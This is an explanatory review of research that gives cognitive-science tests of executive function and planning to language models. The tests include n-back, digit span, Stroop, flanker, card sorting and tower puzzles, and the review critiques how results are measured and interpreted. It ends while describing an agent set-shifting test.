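# Planning and Executive-Function Tasks from Cognitive Science Given to Language Models

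## The human tasks and how a language model is given them

Executive functions are the control processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Psychologists measure them with laboratory tasks such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without notice, moving discs between pegs, or keeping track of a running series of letters. Since 2023 researchers have rewritten many of these tasks as text and given them to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. They want to know whether the models can plan and change course, and they can compare the results with decades of data from healthy adults, children and patients with brain damage.

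### Executive functions and planning

Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, defines these as the effortful mental processes a person needs when acting automatically would be unwise or insufficient. Her examples of lapses are dialing a friend's old number despite knowing the new one, and forgetting to turn off for an errand on the way home.

Psychologists usually divide executive functions into working-memory updating, inhibition and set-shifting. Working memory is the limited store in which a person holds and updates the information needed for a task. According to Diamond, repeating a list of digits takes only short-term memory, while putting them in numerical order takes working memory because the person has to manipulate them. Inhibition means suppressing a strong but wrong response, such as reading the word "green" aloud when it is printed in red and the task is to name the ink colour.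 Set-shifting means dropping a rule that has stopped working and adopting another. Planning builds on these abilities and means choosing a sequence of actions by working out where each would lead before acting.

The three components overlap. Scores on tests of them correlate only moderately, and *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* treats them as related but distinct. Tests also fail to isolate single abilities, a problem psychologists call task impurity. *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning Tasks* gives the example of card sorting, where a score may depend on switching, planning and working memory together. Researchers disagree about whether inhibition is a separate ability, so calling something an inhibition test already takes a side. Diamond reports that computational modelers think a goal held firmly in working memory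 is enough to produce the right response. Their opponents point to older adults, who attend to relevant stimuli as well as anyone but suppress irrelevant ones poorly.

### Goals and habits

A person who always takes the correct turn may have worked out the route or may be repeating a choice that was rewarded before. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) defines an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the person or animal wants that outcome when choosing. A habit comes from past reward and persists regardless of the outcome's current value.

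Planning and habit look alike as long as nothing changes, so experimenters change something to tell them apart. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpalatable and returns the rat to the lever, but gives it no food, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. If the rat presses less than it would for food that has kept its value, its behaviour depends on what it expects to get. If it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit. Changing rewards or connections after learning in this way is called revaluation. It shows whether the animal recomputes its choices or repeats them.

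Planning is a form of goal-directed control. Dolan and Dayan describe it as a search through a tree, with the present situation at the root and a branch for each action and the state it would lead to. The planner compares the courses of action and takes the one with the highest value. This requires an internal model of where each action leads, and it takes a lot of computation. Habitual control does not search, so it takes little computation but adapts slowly.

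Revaluation tests are harder to run on people than this account implies. Dolan and Dayan cite an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which long training left people insensitive to a fall in the value of a reward, as it does rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* later described five failed attempts to produce habits in people by repetition, two of them using Tricomi's task. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because people will keep working for something they still want. An experimenter who revalues something for a language model also needs to check that the change has registered.

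### The tasks

In the 1930s and 1940s the American psychologist Edward Tolman ran rats through mazes to find out whether they learn a chain of responses or something like a map. Rats that had wandered through a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to it. Tolman concluded that they had formed a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places connect that an animal can use to work out new routes. Later researchers extended the idea to connections among people and among abstract states.

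The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from 1948 and was originally meant for studying abstract reasoning and rule-shifting in normal adults, according to the review *Attention/Working Memory and Executive Function in Parkinson's Disease*. It became a clinical test after Brenda Milner, a neuropsychologist in Montreal, gave it to patients who had had part of a frontal lobe surgically removed. She knew that monkeys, dogs and cats with frontal damage fail when a rule they have learned suddenly changes, according to the article *Brenda Milner*.

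The French mathematician Édouard Lucas put the Tower of Hanoi on sale as a toy in 1883. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may not place a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1982 Tim Shallice derived the Tower of London from it to study planning in patients with frontal damage, who rearrange coloured balls on pegs to match a picture. *Development of an Adaptive Computer-Aided Soft Sensor Diagnosis System* points out that the shortest solution to either puzzle often includes moves that take the player further from the goal. Looking ahead therefore helps, and a player who makes only moves that look like progress gets stuck.

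In the n-back task, a person watches a series of items and says whether the current item matches the one n places earlier. Wayne Kirchner used it in 1958 to compare how well younger and older adults keep up with rapidly changing information.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text an experimenter supplies. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own output.

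Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of token. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* it picks that token with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose only two answers are possible, and at *T* = 1 the model picks them with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As *T* approaches zero, the model picks the more likely answer almost every time.

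A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. A standard model is not trained to reason at length before answering, although it will usually show some working if asked to think step by step. A reasoning model has been trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024. The difference matters for planning because the chain of thought becomes part of the text the model continues from. A model can write down where each disc is after every move and use that record for the next move, much as a person uses paper.

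### From laboratory to prompt

Card sorting shows what the conversion involves. In the laboratory a person sees four key cards and places each new card under one of them, and the experimenter says only "right" or "wrong". An invented trial in text might read:

> The options are: 1, one red triangle; 2, two green stars; 3, three yellow crosses; 4, four blue circles. Your last answer was wrong. The next card has three green circles. Reply with the number of the option it belongs to.

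Suppose colour was the rule for the last dozen cards, the rule has just changed to shape, and the model has been told that its last answer, which followed colour, was wrong. The right answer is now 4. An answer of 2 is a perseverative error, a response that follows the old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong. An answer of 3 is wrong but sensible, because the feedback rules out colour without showing whether shape or number has replaced it.

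The prompt replaces the pictures on the cards with text that gives number, colour and shape as separate words. Psychologists had already moved the test from physical cards to a computer screen, but people still had to look at the card and notice which features could matter. Spelling out the features may make the task easier. Diamond reports that children usually cannot switch from sorting by colour to sorting by shape until they are four and a half or five, but can do so at three to three and a half if the colour fills the background of the card and the shape itself has none. Separating the features may not have the same effect on a language model.

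Presenting a task as text also makes scores depend on the prompt's wording and layout, a source of variation the cards did not have. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) wrote three versions of the instructions for each of five tasks and combined them with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. The 30 resulting prompts for each task posed the same problem, but scores differed between them. When one of two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, led by at least ten percentage points under one prompt, there was a 0.16 probability that the other led by at least as much under a different prompt, so a ranking from a single prompt is weak evidence about either model.

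Language models are often given a written description of what a human or animal subject would learn through experience. Tolman's rats learned a maze by running through it, whereas a model may receive the whole layout in a paragraph saying that the kitchen opens onto the hall and the hall onto the garden. For revaluation, a sentence tells the model that the food has moved. Vazquez (2023), in *Artificial Neuropsychology*, gave ChatGPT the starting position, goal and rules of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi in one message and asked for the full sequence of moves. A person sees the new arrangement after each move, but a model answering such a prompt has only the arrangements it writes out itself. Experimenters can keep more of the original task by presenting trials one at a time. For card sorting, de Langis and colleagues ran a single dialogue of 102 cards, with feedback after each answer, and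 changed the rule every 10 to 15 cards. However, their opening message said that the rule would change and gave an example of every possible rule.

A language model given an n-back test in a prompt can still read the whole series of letters, because they stay in its context window. For a person taking the test, the earlier letters disappear, and the difficulty is keeping the last few in mind while new ones arrive. Diamond describes working memory as working with information that is no longer perceptually present. On that description, the model faces a different problem, which is finding the right item among many.

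Models also lack a meaningful equivalent of reaction time, which provides much of the evidence in people. Adults seldom make mistakes on the easier conflict tasks, but they slow down, which is a sign of effort. A model's response time depends on the hardware and on how much text it produces. Vazquez nevertheless counted a shorter time as more efficient planning. That measure makes GPT-3.5 a better planner than GPT-4 on a puzzle that both solved in the fewest moves, because GPT-3.5 took well under half as long, and this is reason enough to distrust the measure. De Langis and colleagues use a better substitute, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which can fall even when the model answers correctly.

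They also argue that because the human versions demand quick answers, the tasks measure automatic cognition, and a model that reasons at length would have an unfair advantage. They left out reasoning models for that reason, and because they needed token probabilities at fixed points in the response. The fairness argument fits poorly with Diamond's definition, under which executive functions are what people use when automatic behaviour fails. It is somewhat persuasive for a task in which a person reacts to a letter in half a second, less so for card sorting, where the person must infer a hidden rule, and hardly at all for the tower puzzles, which people solve by stopping to think.

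Psychologists test dozens of people who differ from one another, while experimenters testing a language model sample the same model repeatedly. De Langis and colleagues collected 3,060 card-sorting answers from each model, using 102 cards under 30 prompts, but all of a model's answers came from the same trained weights. Other experimenters send an identical prompt many times at a temperature above zero. In both cases the answers vary because of wording or chance, so a large sample gives a precise estimate of how one model behaves on one set of prompts but does not show how another model would behave. It also cannot show which abilities vary together across individuals, which is how psychologists identified the three components.

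The tasks or their solutions are usually in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, appears in many textbooks. Vazquez therefore disguised it as a problem about using a crane to move filter platforms between three holes. He also relaxed the rules so that the smallest platform can support the middle one, which makes five moves enough instead of the original seven. Given no hint that the problem was new, GPT-4 used seven moves every time. Five programmers averaged 6.4 moves, so the shorter solution was not obvious to people either, but GPT-4's consistent use of seven suggests that it was reproducing the textbook solution.

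Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. Even with people, a wrong response can be misleading. *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology* (Diamond, 2025) describes infants who watch a toy go into a new hiding place and sometimes look straight at that place while reaching for the old one, failing even though they know where the toy is. A model's wrong answer may likewise have several causes, including poor task comprehension, which means that the model is not doing the task the experimenter intended. A right answer may come from planning, from a remembered solution, or from a prompt that has removed the difficulty. It is therefore unclear what a pass or a failure on one of these tasks shows about a language model.

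## Working memory and inhibition: n-back, digit span, flanker and Stroop

The clearest dispute over what a model's failure means concerns the n-back task. Two research groups tested models on the same letter sequences. One concluded that GPT-3.5 has a working-memory limit much like a person's, and the other concluded that models like it lose track of which task they are doing.

In 2-back, after K and R, another K is a match and a T is not. Someone who answered "match" every time would catch every match, so psychologists set the hit rate (the share of matches caught) against the false-alarm rate (the share of other letters wrongly called matches). The usual score is

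*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Equal rates give a *d*′ of 0, which is no better than guessing. Catching 69% of the matches with 31% false alarms gives about 1, and 98% with 2% gives about 4.

### A human-like limit in GPT-3.5

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks, with 50 sequences for each. Each sequence had 24 letters, including eight matches. The model received one letter per message and replied with "m" or a dash. Its *d*′ fell steeply as *n* rose and was close to 1 at 3-back. They had chosen a *d*′ of around 1 to mark the capacity limit, so they put the model's capacity at about three. Human performance also drops sharply at 3-back, and they suggested that the mechanisms might be similar in some respects.

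GPT-4 stayed well above the threshold at all three levels. Gong and colleagues did not look for its limit beyond 3-back because of the cost.

Some of their other results fit poorly with a limit on how many items the model can hold. In a spatial version, an X moved around a grid drawn in text, and GPT-3.5 did better on a seven-by-seven grid than on a three-by-three one, though it had just as many positions to remember. Telling the model after each letter whether its last answer was right did not help. At 2-back, its *d*′ was reliably above 1 without feedback but not with it. They also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, but the prompt told the model to answer before explaining, so the explanation could not affect the answer.

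### Which task the model was doing

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reran the n-back sequences but changed how the model had to reply. It had to name the current letter and the letter *n* places back, then say whether they were identical or different. Unlike a bare "m" or dash, this reply shows which letters the model compared.

Suppose a model is given instructions for a 2-back task but compares each letter with the one just before it.

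| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct 2-back answer | Letter one back | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | different | none | different |
| 2 | R | none | different | K | different |
| 3 | K | K | identical | R | different |
| 4 | K | R | different | K | identical |
| 5 | T | K | different | K | different |
| 6 | K | K | identical | T | different |
| 7 | T | T | identical | K | different |
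| 8 | T | K | different | T | identical |

The model's eight answers are all correct if scored as 1-back, but only three are correct if scored as 2-back, where it misses every match and raises two false alarms. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person made such systematic errors, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the task.

The eight models tested fell into three tiers of performance on the n-back task. All eight named the correct letter every time at 1-back. The figures below are the shares of letters named correctly in the harder versions.

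| Tier | Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| High | Qwen 2 72B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Low | Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Low | Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Low | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.09 | 0.08 |

To find out what the weaker models were doing, Hu and Lewis tested one open model from each tier. They gave each model *n*-back instructions, supplied replies that would be correct for an *m*-back task, and averaged the log probability the model assigned to the letters named in those replies. A model that has understood 2-back instructions should assign the highest probability to 2-back replies. Llama 3.1 70B did so from the instructions alone. Gemma 2 27B favoured 1-back replies at first, but favoured 2-back replies when the prompt also included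 a worked demonstration of 24 letters. Qwen 1.5 14B favoured 1-back replies even with the demonstration.

Qwen 1.5 14B did no better with the kind of practice a human subject would get. Hu and Lewis gave it ten sequences of four letters and corrected it after each one, but it never got two in a row right. It started to copy the wording of the corrections and name "the letter 2 steps ago", but the letter it gave was the one immediately before. A shortage of memory is unlikely to explain this, since each sequence had only four letters.

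The middle tier failed differently. Gemma 2 27B began most 2-back sequences correctly but drifted toward 1-back answers, which overtook 2-back answers about halfway through. At 3-back, it drifted toward 2-back answers sooner. Hu and Lewis suspected that the model's own errors caused the drift, since each answer becomes part of the text the model continues from. To test this, they replaced the start of the model's answer history with answers they had written themselves. The more 1-back answers the history contained, the more the model went on to give, despite the instructions and the demonstration. A history of correct answers had a much weaker effect. They describe GPT-3.5 as drifting in the same way, but they report step-by-step curves and altered histories only for Gemma.

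Llama 3.1 70B did well enough that Hu and Lewis tested it on every level from 1-back to 10-back. At 8-, 9- and 10-back, it named the right letter 75%, 66% and 57% of the time, and its "identical" or "different" labels were right 83%, 78% and 72% of the time. The labels are less informative because only a third of the letters are matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67%. When they showed it a full demonstration of every easier level before the test, it named the right letter at 10-back 72% of the time.

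Accuracy therefore falls as *n* grows, even in a model that understands the task. But for every *n* below 10, the model gave the correct distance the highest probability, with lower probabilities on either side. This looks more like miscounting positions than forgetting the letters.

Hu and Lewis attribute the weak scores at least partly to poor comprehension. A later study, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 54 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. In 2-back, people wrongly called 7% of ordinary non-matching letters matches, and the models 33%. These figures exclude lures, letters chosen to tempt people into a false match, which were counted separately. Doing the wrong *n*-back task would not explain the models' errors, because a model correctly doing 1-back would reject most ordinary non-matches. Sixteen models gave almost the same answer every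 time, but the excess of false alarms was nearly as large without them.

### Digit span and the meaning of capacity

In the digit-span task, a person sees or hears a list such as 7 2 9 4 and repeats it. In the backward version, the person gives the list in reverse order, 4 9 2 7. The usual score is the length of the longest list the person can reproduce without a mistake.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin et al., 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two reasoning models from the Qwen3 series. On digit span, the people averaged 6.88 digits, while all nine models repeated lists of up to twenty digits perfectly. The models also scored close to the maximum on backward span and on 1-back to 3-back. No published scores for newer models on these tasks could be found, but at these lengths they could score little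 higher.

Hou and colleagues found less favorable results in a much larger group of models, which included very small ones and only three reasoning models. When repeating nine-digit lists forward, the models were right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When repeating three-digit lists backward, the models were right only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits were equally visible to the models in both versions, so the difference probably comes from having to reverse them. Wang and colleagues report near-perfect scores even for Llama 3 8B, although Hu and Lewis put the closely related Llama 3.1 8B in their lowest n-back tier. Task presentation evidently matters a great deal for models of this size.

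De Langis and colleagues (2025) found the same split between holding and manipulating information using CognitivEval, their 30-prompt method. They reported that language models had strong short-term memory, notably weaker working memory and weak inhibition. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to reasoning models. According to Hou and colleagues, it covers seven tasks and ten models and compares the models with published human norms.

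Probably none of these scores measures capacity, because the list stays in the model's context window. Hou and colleagues say that their span scores are not capacity estimates. The context window is a kind of limit, but even the smallest they used, 4,096 tokens, is far longer than any list in these tasks.

Language models find the right item using attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier token when the model computes the next one. Hu and Lewis found a component of Qwen 2 72B that, in one sequence, placed on average 72% of its attention on the letter *n* places back. The highest figure for the much weaker Qwen 1.5 14B was 39%. But Llama 3.1 70B, the best model on the task, never exceeded 9%, so a model can do well without focusing strongly on one letter.

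Letting a model write the letters down also changes what n-back tests. When Hu and Lewis had the models recite the last *n* letters before each answer, accuracy rose significantly, even in the lowest tier. They reported this only for comparison, because a person would not have time to recite the letters. A reasoning model can do the same in its chain of thought without being told to. In Hou and colleagues' 2-back test, only the three reasoning models (Qwen3 4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1) separated true matches from lures better than people did.

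Wang and colleagues had models write notes into a store with four slots, a number based on an estimate of human capacity. They then took the original text away, so the models had to answer from the notes alone. Scores on the working-memory tasks became much more like people's, but the errors did not. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Models using the store did so 94% of the time, and they often left off the end of the list. The experiment shows how a model behaves under an imposed limit, but it doesn't reveal a limit that the model already had.

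### Flanker and Stroop

In the flanker task, the participant reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row. The surrounding arrows point the same way in → → → → → and the opposite way in ← ← → ← ←. Psychologists compare accuracy and speed on the two kinds of row to gauge how well a person suppresses the response that the outer arrows suggest. Hou and colleagues found that conflicting arrows raised the error rate by 6 percentage points in people and by 12.5 in models. The 95% interval for the difference between these increases runs from slightly below zero to 14 points, so the models as a group may be no more distractible than people.

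Even if a model clearly did worse on flanker trials where the arrows conflict than on trials where they agree, the cause would be ambiguous. A person sees at once which arrow is in the middle, but a model has to work out the position from a string of symbols. If it picks the wrong arrow, it still answers correctly when all the arrows agree and fails when they conflict. Trouble finding the middle arrow could therefore be mistaken for poor inhibition.

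The Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red, creates a stronger conflict because adults read words automatically. The score is the drop in accuracy or speed compared with trials where the word and colour agree. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label, which the model had to report while ignoring the word. Conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. Most errors were the one the task is designed to provoke, giving the word itself, which the models did on 38% of conflict trials and people on 4%. However, the models were choosing between two pieces of text, whereas people have to suppress the habit of reading to name a colour.

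*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) offers better evidence that habit is involved. It used log probabilities to measure how much a word's ordinary meaning interfered when 11 models were told to treat the word as having a new meaning. The average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats across models, or a factor of roughly 4 to 15 in probability. Interference increased with the strength of the ordinary association, as expected if the model has to override a habit. The increase was only 0.086 nats for each additional nat of association strength.

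In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) made the Stroop task harder by lengthening the list of words. They argue that transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no explicit counterpart to the executive control that lets people resolve conflicts. In PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*, Patel explains that they chose the Stroop task because these models owe their success to their attention mechanism. According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o was 91% accurate on very short lists but 15% accurate on lists of 40 words, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, also came close to total failure on long lists.

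This large drop in performance does not necessarily reflect a failure of inhibition. Hou and colleagues describe the task as a visual Stroop test, so the models also had to read colours from an image and keep their place among 40 words. Only the additional loss compared with an equally long list without conflict can count as interference. The shared word "attention" is not evidence of failed inhibition either, since the models' mechanism for weighting tokens may not do what attention does in people. No long-list results for models released in 2026 could be found.

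De Langis and colleagues report that reasoning models often do not fully make up for the weaknesses in attentional control and flexibility, even though long reasoning lets a model restate the rule before each answer. They think such models might do so in future. By contrast, the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested had near-perfect memory scores.

### A dementia screening test

In a 2024 *BMJ* paper, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test doctors use to screen people for cognitive decline. It combines memory and attention questions with drawing and copying. According to *DiAbot*, a paper about a chatbot for dementia screening, the models performed inconsistently, several scored below the standard cut-off, and they showed visuospatial deficits.

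The cut-off has no clinical meaning for a language model. It comes from comparing healthy people with patients, and a low score is a reason to examine someone for a decline from an earlier level. A model has no such earlier level and no brain disease. Some questions also depend on information or abilities that a chatbot may lack. The test asks for today's date and the name of the place, which a model cannot know unless its software supplies them. It also asks for a drawing of a clock, which a text-only system can at best imitate with characters. Failing to draw a clock is worrying in a person because that person could once draw one. In the chatbots of 2024 it was evidence of poor drawing or spatial reasoning, which the individual item scores show better than the total does.

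## Card sorting and switching between rules

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is the best-known test of set-shifting. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) used it to test three models released in 2024 and concluded that they could match people. Researchers have since found that some newer models switch rules easily, while others keep returning to a rule that feedback has already excluded.

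### The test and its scores

The player sorts each new card under one of four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. After each sort, the player hears only "right" or "wrong". The rule is always to match by colour, shape or number. After a fixed run of correct sorts, usually ten, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so.

In the example below, both players have sorted nine cards correctly by colour. Trial 1 completes the run, and the rule then changes to shape.

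| Trial | New card | Rule | Correct key card | Flexible player | Perseverating player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two red circles | colour | 1 | 1, right | 1, right |
| 2 | four green crosses | shape | 3 | 2, wrong | 2, wrong |
| 3 | one blue star | shape | 2 | 1, wrong | 4, wrong |
| 4 | four yellow triangles | shape | 1 | 1, right | 3, wrong |
| 5 | two red crosses | shape | 3 | 3, right | 1, wrong |
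| 6 | three blue triangles | shape | 1 | 1, right | 4, wrong |

Neither player could have avoided the error on trial 2, because nothing had signalled the change. The flexible player then tries number, finds that it is wrong too, and is left with shape, while the other player keeps sorting by colour.

The main score is categories completed, the number of full runs of correct sorts. Psychologists also count perseverative errors, like those the second player makes from trial 3 on. They record a failure to maintain set, which means losing a rule after finding it, when a player gets at least five cards in a row right but makes a mistake before reaching ten.

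A low count of perseverative errors can be misleading. Someone who answers at random will almost never complete a run of correct answers, so the rule rarely changes and there is usually no old rule to go back to.

### Answering with and without written reasoning

Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, tested several models on card sorting and the Letter-Number Test, another neuropsychological test. Some models failed to switch between tasks within one conversation but succeeded at the same tasks in separate conversations, so their difficulty was with switching. Other models switched without trouble.

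Hao and colleagues tested three standard models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a 64-card version of the test. They presented the cards as either images or text, and either asked for the answer alone or told the model to first write out its observations and its current guess at the rule. Each model took the test ten times under each of the four combinations. Thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 35 took it on a web page and completed 4.7 categories on average.

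| Model | Image, answer only | Text, answer only | Image, with reasoning | Text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Written reasoning made by far the largest difference, likely in part because a bare answer such as "4" leaves no record of the rule behind it. A model that has written "I am sorting by colour" can reread that sentence when its next answer turns out to be wrong.

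Without reasoning, the models also perseverated heavily, and the averages understate how much. Claude averaged 15.9 perseverative errors per run with text cards. The mean and spread of its scores imply that it completed one category in five runs and none in the other five. Only the five successful runs could contain perseverative errors, so they must have averaged about 32 each, on the roughly 48 cards that remained after the first category. With reasoning, Claude averaged 6.3 per run, compared with 6.9 for people. Hao and colleagues' formula also counts the first error after each rule change as perseverative, so about five of Claude's 6.3 were unavoidable.

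Errors in reading the images explain only part of the performance gap between images and text. Claude identified every colour, shape and number correctly in the images, yet it completed almost no categories when it had to answer immediately. The other two models miscounted the symbols on about 3% of cards, and GPT-4o nearly always reported six cards instead of five. Completing a category takes ten correct sorts in a row, so an occasional misreading can undo most of a run.

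To check whether the models had memorised the test, Hao and colleagues disguised it as a task of classifying alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models again did poorly without reasoning and well with it, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their success.

The instructions mattered more. They told the models that the rule would depend on only one of the three features and never on a combination. When Hao and colleagues removed the statement about combinations, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. Gemini and GPT-4o reached the human level only when they were told that the rule never combined features.

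Hao and colleagues also told the models to play patients with poor goal maintenance, poor inhibition or poor updating. When playing a patient with poor inhibition, Claude completed 1.5 categories and Gemini 1.7. Hao and colleagues see a resemblance to patients with frontal damage and suggest that the models may have an architecture for set-shifting similar to the brain's.

The results do not support a claim that strong. Hao and colleagues write that poor inhibition did the most damage in all the models, but GPT-4o completed 4.2 categories when playing someone with poor inhibition and only 3.5 when playing someone with poor goal maintenance. Poor updating should make a player cling to old rules, but in Claude it raised perseverative errors less (from 6.3 to 8.6) than other errors (from 2.0 to 7.5). Hao and colleagues concede that the models may be reproducing stereotypes of patients, which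 a model can do by following the description in the prompt, whatever its own architecture.

### Newer models, images and a fourth rule

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models from 2025 on NeuroCognition, a battery that combines card sorting with two other tasks. In Raven's matrices, the player works out the missing piece of a pattern. In a spatial working-memory task, the player must search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves. The models reasoned before each answer in card sorting.

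The rule changed after five correct sorts in a row. The easy version had the usual three rules, and the hard version added the background colour of the card as a fourth. If a model needed *g*ᵢ answers to complete rule *i*, and the test contained *N* rules, its score was

*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 5/*g*ᵢ,

with nothing for an unfinished rule. A score of 1 is practically out of reach. After a change in the easy version, even a perfect reasoner will normally get one card wrong and then have to guess between the two remaining rules. That takes six or seven answers, which earns about 0.77 on average. Easy-version scores between about 0.75 and 0.86 are therefore close to the best the test allows, and the differences among them may be luck.

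| Player | Text, easy | Text, hard | Image, easy | Image, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
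| GLM 4.6V | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| People, earlier answers hidden | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People, earlier answers shown | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The top four models do about as well as people in every column. The two Grok models and o4-mini match people with text but do far worse when the cards are shown as images. Haznitrama and colleagues report a significant advantage for text across the ten models, but it comes mostly from these weaker models, and Gemini 3 Pro does slightly better with images.

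Three models had serious trouble even with text, so reasoning before every answer does not guarantee flexibility. They failed in different ways. On the hard text version, GLM 4.5V found the first rule within seven answers on average and never lost a rule once it had got three cards in a row right. But on 68% of the turns where feedback had already excluded at least one rule, it followed an excluded rule, which is perseveration in a broad sense. In the easy version, its successor GLM 4.6V did this on only 12% of such turns, but it had trouble finding a rule in the first place and needed 29 answers on average to complete the first one. Although it is the newer model, it also scored far below GLM 4.5V on easy text.

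One objection to the text version is that a model, unlike a person taking the usual test, can reread its earlier answers and the feedback on them. Human results help answer this objection, though the sample was only 11 young adults. When Haznitrama and colleagues showed people the same record, their average card-sorting score rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. The rule never appears in the record, so the player still has to infer it. On the spatial task, where people's mistakes were mostly forgetting which boxes they had opened, their score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 with the record.

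On that task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with hard images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them. The text added no information about the boxes, so the images caused the lower score. The result on Raven's matrices was the opposite of the one on card sorting. Four models did better on multiple-choice text items when Haznitrama and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning.

Across ten models, average scores on the whole battery, which covers more than card sorting, correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 general benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.97. Scores on hard text card sorting correlated at only 0.24, which is not significant, with a benchmark of how much an earlier task in a conversation disturbs the next one. Little evidence so far suggests that a model's card-sorting score predicts how well it switches between tasks elsewhere.

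### Agents whose tools stop working

*Reflection-Bench* (2024) draws on cognitive psychology to test language models for epistemic agency, roughly the capacity to form beliefs about a changing environment and revise them. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) counts it and the work of Hao and colleagues among the closest forerunners of a test for agents, but objects that these tests examine a model on its own. An agent is a model that acts by calling software tools, and it runs inside a harness, a program that supplies tool descriptions, instructions and the results of earlier calls.

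In Ye's main test, an agent arranges meetings over 90 turns. It has three groups of tools, A, B and C, which all do the same job, but only one group works at a time. A call to any other group returns only a failure notice. A works at first, and B replaces it after turn 15. After turns 40 and 65, the test branches, and the working group either changes to an earlier one or to one that has not worked before, or stays the same as a control.

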